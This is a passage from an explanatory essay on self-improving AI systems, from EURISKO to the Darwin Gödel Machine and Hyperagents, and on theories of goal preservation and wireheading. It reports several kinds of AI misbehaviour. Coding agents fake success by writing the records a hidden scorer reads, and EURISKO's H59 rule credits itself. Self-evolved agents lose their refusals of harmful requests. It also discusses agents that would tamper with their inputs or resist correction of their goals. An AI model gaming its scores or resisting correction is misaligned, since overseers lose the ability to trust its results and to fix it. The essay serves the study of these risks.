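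The agents could not edit the scoring code, which Zhang and colleagues had hidden from them, but they produced the records it read. H59 had exploited the same weakness in EURISKO, and some of GenProg's patches had interfered with their tests in a similar way. This kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the scoring code, so hiding it did help.

People discovered the false success because they could read each modification in the archive. For future systems, Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest, an idea close to Lenat's protected layer in EURISKO. Such a part could have prevented this false success only if it had kept its own record of tool use.

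### Successors that can edit more of themselves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a procedure written by the researchers turns each agent's test logs into instructions for the next improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite this procedure too. They wanted a system that could improve at tasks other than coding, where getting better at the task does not make an agent better at editing itself.

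The researchers ran each version five times. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the older system's. Accuracy at predicting whether conferences would accept research papers rose from 0% to 71%, but the zero is misleading because the starting agent gave its answers in the wrong format. The older system reached 59% on this task after people adapted it by hand, and the difference was not statistically significant.

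Another task was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. In the final test, the robot had to raise its body as high as possible. The older system, even after people had adapted it, often wrote rewards that trained the robot to stand tall, much like Krcah's motionless towers. The new system's rewards almost always trained the robot to jump.

Zhang and colleagues kept the scoring code, the task data and the language model outside the agents' reach, partly to prevent them from gaming the evaluation. In the main experiments, they also kept the method for choosing parents fixed. They acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, in which each gain speeds up the next.

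*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* describes Dream-RSI, which improves its search strategy by replaying past discoveries but leaves the coding agent unchanged. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the work on coding agents with a method called comparative evolution.

The designs differ in what the system can change and in what people have to supply:

| Design | Test for a rewrite | What people must get right |
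|---|---|---|
| Success-story algorithm | Reward has come faster since the change | The reward signal |
| Gödel machine | A proof of higher expected utility | The utility function and the axioms |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent works, and better scores bring more offspring | The benchmark and the records it reads |
| Hyperagents | As above, with an editable improvement procedure | The scores for each task |

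### Gains that the tests count and losses they miss

A self-improving system can pass every test and still lose something its owners value if no test covers it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself lead to undesirable or harmful results. They studied agents that change their language model, memory, tools or working methods.

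One coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary coding problems from SWE-bench and stored the strategies it had learned as notes. Its language model did not change. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code, with and without the notes. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the notes to 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nothing in the SWE-bench work had tested whether the agent would still refuse harmful requests.

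Training can have the same effect. In the Absolute-Zero method, a model sets itself coding tasks and learns from solving them. Shao and colleagues tested models trained this way and found that all of them had become less safe. Safety declined gradually in the two models they followed through 200 training steps. A computer-using agent that had chosen its own training tasks stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

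An agent can also learn from its memory to satisfy a poor measure. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent could look up past actions and the feedback they had received. In one, a user had been shot, and a medical agent offered only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. Leading models took such shortcuts in more than 60% of the cases, against the interests of users or the business the agent worked for. The researchers deliberately put misleading patterns in the histories, so this figure doesn't show how often agents would go wrong in ordinary use.

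Agents built on leading models created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases, and they failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time.

If reward came only from solved problems, the success-story algorithm would have kept the notes as long as the coding agent solved problems faster with them, so it would not have prevented the agent's loss of caution. A Gödel machine whose utility function counted only solved problems could also have adopted the notes, given a proof that they helped. Both designs protect past gains only as measured by their own reward or utility function.

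Adding the missing quality to the test would help. For instance, the system could reject any new notes that lowered its refusal rate below 95% on a fixed set of harmful requests. This would have caught the problem with the coding agent, but not the medical one, whose advice involved nothing to refuse. Someone still has to think of each requirement or discover it through a failure.

Automated searches could find some of these failures. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune argues that open-ended methods can make AI safer by finding surprising weaknesses in models that developers can then fix. He wrote the essay after co-founding Recursive Superintelligence, a company focused on self-improving AI, which he believes humanity will build in any case. But a search for weaknesses needs its own test for failure. If that test counts any calm, polite answer as good, the search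 will miss the advice to breathe deeply.

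## What lessons have people drawn from these episodes, and do they follow?

Clune expects self-improving programs to keep making discoveries, but Lenat, who built one of the first, gave up on the approach. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Other people saw Lenat's program EURISKO as an early warning about machines that improve themselves, or as a few bugs that made a good story.

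### Lenat's case for common sense

By Lenat's rough count, each interesting discovery in AM depended on about 24 heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries, so the number of discoveries would be about equal to the number of heuristics. AM had about 250 heuristics and couldn't write more, so it would run out after roughly 250 discoveries. When Lenat added heuristics by hand, AM made a few more discoveries and then ran down again.

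EURISKO could write its own heuristics, but its heuristics for finding new ones also stopped being productive after a dozen or so uses. Each extra level of heuristics delayed the point at which the program ran out of new results but did not prevent it. Lenat estimated that 100 heuristics might yield 1,000 results, and that 100 heuristics about heuristics might yield 1,000 heuristics, which might then yield 10,000 results.

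Lenat thought people don't stall like this because they can draw analogies from a vast store of everyday knowledge. A doctor who knows something about warfare might think of encircling an infection. He expected Cyc to give a program this kind of knowledge. Once the program had enough, it would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments.

Cyc grew to about 30 million statements and took around $200 million and 2,000 person-years, but the independent learning never began. This counts against Lenat's method of entering knowledge as logical statements more than against his view that a program needs a great deal of knowledge to select promising changes. Language models have since acquired broad knowledge from ordinary text, and the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on one to propose useful edits to its code. Its success fits Lenat's view.

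EURISKO's own record is less clear. Its greatest success was in the game Traveller, where it had little information beyond the rules but also had a simulator, in which it ran some 10,000 battles, according to Johnson. In number theory it could calculate examples, but no result was as clear as a lost battle, and it found no powerful new heuristics. A shortage of clear tests explains this difference at least as well as a shortage of common sense.

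### Hanson and Yudkowsky on why EURISKO stopped

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, debated whether an AI could improve itself explosively. A book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues collects the exchange. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, when a process good at improving other processes is turned on itself, we should "either see it flatline, or FOOM", where FOOM means explosive growth in ability. He considered steady progress at a human pace extremely unlikely.

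The debate compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which each split atom releases neutrons that can split others. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to k more. A program that starts with 100 improvements will end up with:

```
100 × (1 + k + k² + k³ + ...) = 100 / (1 − k)     if k is below 1
```

The total is 200 if k is 0.5 and 1,000 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the improvements never stop. On this view, EURISKO stopped improving because each gain led to too few further gains.

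In his 2008 post *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky wrote that EURISKO stopped improving because it lacked "insight", his term in the earlier *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* for the abstract knowledge that lets people search among possibilities much faster than by trial and error. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was speculating about why EURISKO had stopped, and dismissing Cyc as a waste of Lenat's life, without addressing Lenat's own explanation, which Hanson found plausible. If Lenat is right that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, no single clever redesign is likely to set off an intelligence explosion.

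The same disagreement had appeared ten years earlier, in a 1998 exchange on the Extropians mailing list. One writer cited Lenat's conclusion that most of the big wins had already been found and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. The other replied that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many smaller ones.

EURISKO's results can't settle this, because nobody reran the program with deeper principles or with millions of facts. Nobody measured k either, and any measurement would have included the feedback Lenat gave during his morning inspections.

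Later events favour each side on different points. Hanson expected programs that could use Cyc to arrive well before programs that could use ordinary writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing without Cyc. Yudkowsky's rule works best if k stays constant. If a system finds the easy improvements first, k falls as it improves, and the system can make large gains before levelling off. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on SWE-bench fit neither a flat line nor an explosion, but they are only a weak counterexample to the rule because the system could not change its language model.

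### The argument against rebuilding EURISKO

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), proposed writing an open-source version to find out whether Lenat's results were real. Yudkowsky objected, and was glad that Lenat had not published the code. He argued that a safe self-improving AI must modify itself precisely, which requires a precise theory of its own intelligence. EURISKO instead tried things and kept whatever worked. He did not think EURISKO itself was advanced enough to be dangerous, but he thought any attempt even slightly better than all earlier ones had a noticeable chance of going badly wrong, because nobody knew how many harmless steps would come before the harmful one.

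Several people replied that AI was nowhere near that point. One cited a 2005 paper, presented at a leading conference, that tested its learning program on a simulated monkey in a five-by-five playroom. Another thought even a limited EURISKO would be worth having as an example of intelligence outside animal brains. When someone compared trial-and-error AI to building aircraft by adding feathers, another participant replied that trial and error had produced working aeroplanes before theory did.

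One participant suggested restricting the program to mathematics, letting it output only proofs, and resetting it after every run. A critic replied that once others knew how the design worked, they could adapt it for less restricted uses.

Another participant thought the warnings were themselves dangerous, since they might discourage talented people from building software that humanity would need to survive. An opponent split this claim into six conditions, guessed a probability for each, and multiplied them to get about 1 in 50,000. The result depends heavily on the guesses. Raising the chance that fear of AI would seriously disrupt progress from 1% to 50%, for example, would change the answer to about 1 in 1,000.

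Others doubted that EURISKO had worked at all. One called it a "mechanical Turk", after the chess machine with a person hidden inside. Another argued that its improvements to itself were trivial ones Lenat could have made by hand, and that the Traveller win was ordinary machine learning on a formal puzzle.

The code recovered in 2023 runs, which rules out the crudest version of this doubt. It doesn't show how much EURISKO could discover without Lenat, and it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose main concern was what people might build next. EURISKO's history supports his point about precision, since Lenat often learned what an edit did only after something had gone wrong. That history shows that imprecise self-modification is unreliable, but it gives little reason to expect it to become explosive.

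### Omohundro's agents that guard their goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, used EURISKO in an argument about much more capable machines. Steve Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of these was a drive to protect one's own goals, for which he argued roughly as follows:

1. A system that has goals and can look ahead will choose the actions it expects to serve those goals.
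2. Changing its own code is one such action, and the change may affect everything it does afterwards.
3. A change to its goals would leave a future version working for something else. If an arsonist altered a book-loving agent so that it loved burning books, the agent would destroy the books it had collected.
4. By the system's present goals, that would be a disaster. The system will therefore guard its utility function, for example by keeping spare copies and checking them for errors.

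In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored form, or it might take up so much memory that deleting an unused part was worthwhile. Or an agent might add a desire for revenge and let its enemies see it, to deter an attack.

Omohundro also discussed counterfeit utility, which looks like real success but isn't. His example was EURISKO's self-crediting rule, H59, although the evidence for it comes only from Lenat. Omohundro wrote that the rule credited itself with proposing other highly rated rules, whereas Lenat had written that it credited itself with conjectures.

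Omohundro then imagined a chess machine that keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its utility function is the number of games it will win, and it understands what winning means, it can predict that raising the counter would win no games and would take time away from chess, so it leaves the counter alone and protects it. If its utility function is instead the number in the counter, it will raise that number as soon as it can. Omohundro concluded that an agent able to modify itself must understand itself and represent its true goals, rather than a signal that stands in for them.

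EURISKO met neither condition. Worth was a stand-in signal, much like the counter, and EURISKO had no model of what Worth was supposed to measure. It also did not predict how keeping H59 would affect its later discoveries. H59 therefore illustrates the vulnerability but provides no evidence for the defence that Omohundro predicted. Lenat had to supply the defence himself by protecting part of the code.

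The true goal is also much easier to represent in chess than in most other work. Chess has an exact definition of winning, but Lenat could not write an exact definition of interesting mathematics. If EURISKO had been able to look ahead and protect its goals, it would have protected whatever Lenat had written down. That would have kept out parasites, but it might also have stopped Lenat from correcting a poor measure.

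*AI prediction case study 5* classifies Omohundro's argument as a philosophical one, supported by expert judgement. It separates the claim that AI systems could have such drives from the stronger claim that they very likely would. The chess example supports the weaker claim, but whether AI systems very likely would have these drives depends on how people build them.

In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy was more doubtful that capable machines would protect themselves in this way. He considered wireheading, in which a system triggers its reward directly instead of earning it, an unsolved problem for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever for stimulation until they died. Yampolskiy expected Lenat's remedy of putting the reward code out of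 reach to work for early systems, but thought a superintelligent one might break the protection or persuade someone to remove it.

### When does an agent keep its utility function?

Tom Everitt and colleagues gave Omohundro's argument a mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Their agents choose two things at every step: an action in the world, and the policy or utility function to use from then on. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent values a plan by adding up the utility it expects at each step, with later steps counting for less:

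```
value = u1 + γ × u2 + γ² × u3 + ...     where γ is between 0 and 1
```

The paper compares three ways of calculating this value when the agent can change itself.

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy would still choose its actions after any change.
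- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that the changed policy will choose its actions.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Suppose, to add some numbers, that the agent wins 60% of its games before the change and gets a utility of 1 for each win. After the change, its utility would no longer depend on how it played, and it would win only 5%. If each step is one game and the discount factor γ is 0.9, winning every future game would be worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

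| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects perfect scores because its new utility function will award them whatever happens. The ignorant agent expects no difference because it doesn't account for the change's effect on its play. Only the realistic agent predicts the lost games and counts them as losses.

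Everitt and colleagues proved general results for three kinds of agent. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always gives the top score is an optimal choice. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function.

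The proof of the last result goes one step at a time. Suppose a new policy would lead the agent to choose badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so the bad choice lowers the new policy's expected value. An agent that has acted optimally so far will therefore reject that policy, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. It might also adopt a policy that would make it act badly in situations it will never reach.

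Omohundro's prediction thus holds for agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge them by their present goals. The Gödel machine is designed to do both. EURISKO fits none of the three definitions, because it arrived at its changes by trying edits rather than by calculating their long-term value. Some of its failures still look similar from outside, since overwriting Lisp's atoms resembles the accidents of an ignorant agent, and changing its standards so that it could succeed by doing nothing resembles the hedonistic agent's choice.

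The theorem assumes that the agent knows what every modification will do, which a real program would have to learn. It also covers only changes to the utility function, not to the information the function receives. A realistic chess agent could still tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins that never happened.

Keeping the original goal can also cause problems. If the designers specified that goal wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the goal to change as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run and the agent may not value what it would find.

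### Bugs, selection and famous stories

A sceptic can accept this mathematics and still deny that it has much to do with the old programs. H59 was a bug in a small research program, and words such as "cheating" and "suicide" make such bugs sound like signs of a mind with its own aims.

Selection is also different from preference. A parasite in Tierra spreads because it leaves more copies, and it doesn't compare possible futures. An agent with preferences can compare outcomes before they happen, so it could avoid a threat it had never met or look for ways around a restriction. Omohundro expected capable systems to treat barriers to self-improvement as problems to solve, but Lenat reported no attempt by EURISKO's rules to get around the protected code. Ofria's organisms in Avida did get around a restriction, but only through random mutation.

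Famous stories like the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected are also a biased sample. If 1% of projects fail memorably, 1,000 projects will produce about ten stories, the same number as twenty projects with a 50% failure rate. Someone who hears only the stories can't tell the two cases apart.

The examples also overlap more than they seem to. Yampolskiy's two historical cases of wireheading in machines both come from EURISKO. For the case in which the program spent the night doing nothing, he cites Lenat's 1983 work, which makes the account look like a report from the time, but the passage matches a recollection Lenat published in 1998.

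These objections are strong against any claim that EURISKO or Tierra had a hidden wish to escape control, but weaker against the claim that selection exploits its own measures. Such exploitation requires no wishes, only a way to raise the score that is easier to find than a way to do the work. Unlike an ordinary bug, one that raises its own score tends to become more common. A participant in the *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* discussion made a similar point about future machines, suggesting "really powerful optimization process" as a better term than "intelligence".

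The evidence for this claim goes beyond famous stories. Grefenstette measured how much undeserved credit a blunder received. Clune and colleagues ran 50 contests in Avida, and organisms that could never improve won all of them. Qi and colleagues checked every patch in GenProg's published set and found that most of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. Repeated trials and complete counts like these don't depend on anyone choosing the most surprising cases.

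These episodes provide no direct evidence that a system will defend its goals or improve itself explosively. Those predictions concern agents that can model themselves and plan ahead, and the early programs could do neither to any useful degree.

### How recent work uses the old programs

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) disputes the standard argument that an AI able to improve itself will do so because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Omohundro's own premises give one reason to doubt that argument, since a system that wants to preserve its goals has a reason to refuse a rewrite that might change them. Salib also warns that focusing on unlikely routes to disaster could distract people from likelier ones, and accepts that humans might build dangerous AI even without self-improvement.

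A LessWrong encyclopedia entry still describes EURISKO as one of the first recursively self-improving systems. Liu's 2025 essay uses AM and EURISKO mainly to explain why Lenat turned to Cyc. *Note to Self*, also from 2025, uses the surviving records to correct the story of the Traveller tournament.

Other recent projects build on the designs of the early programs. Ashford and colleagues did this with Barricelli's numbers, *Digital Red Queen* with Core War, and *Economy of Minds* with Hayek.
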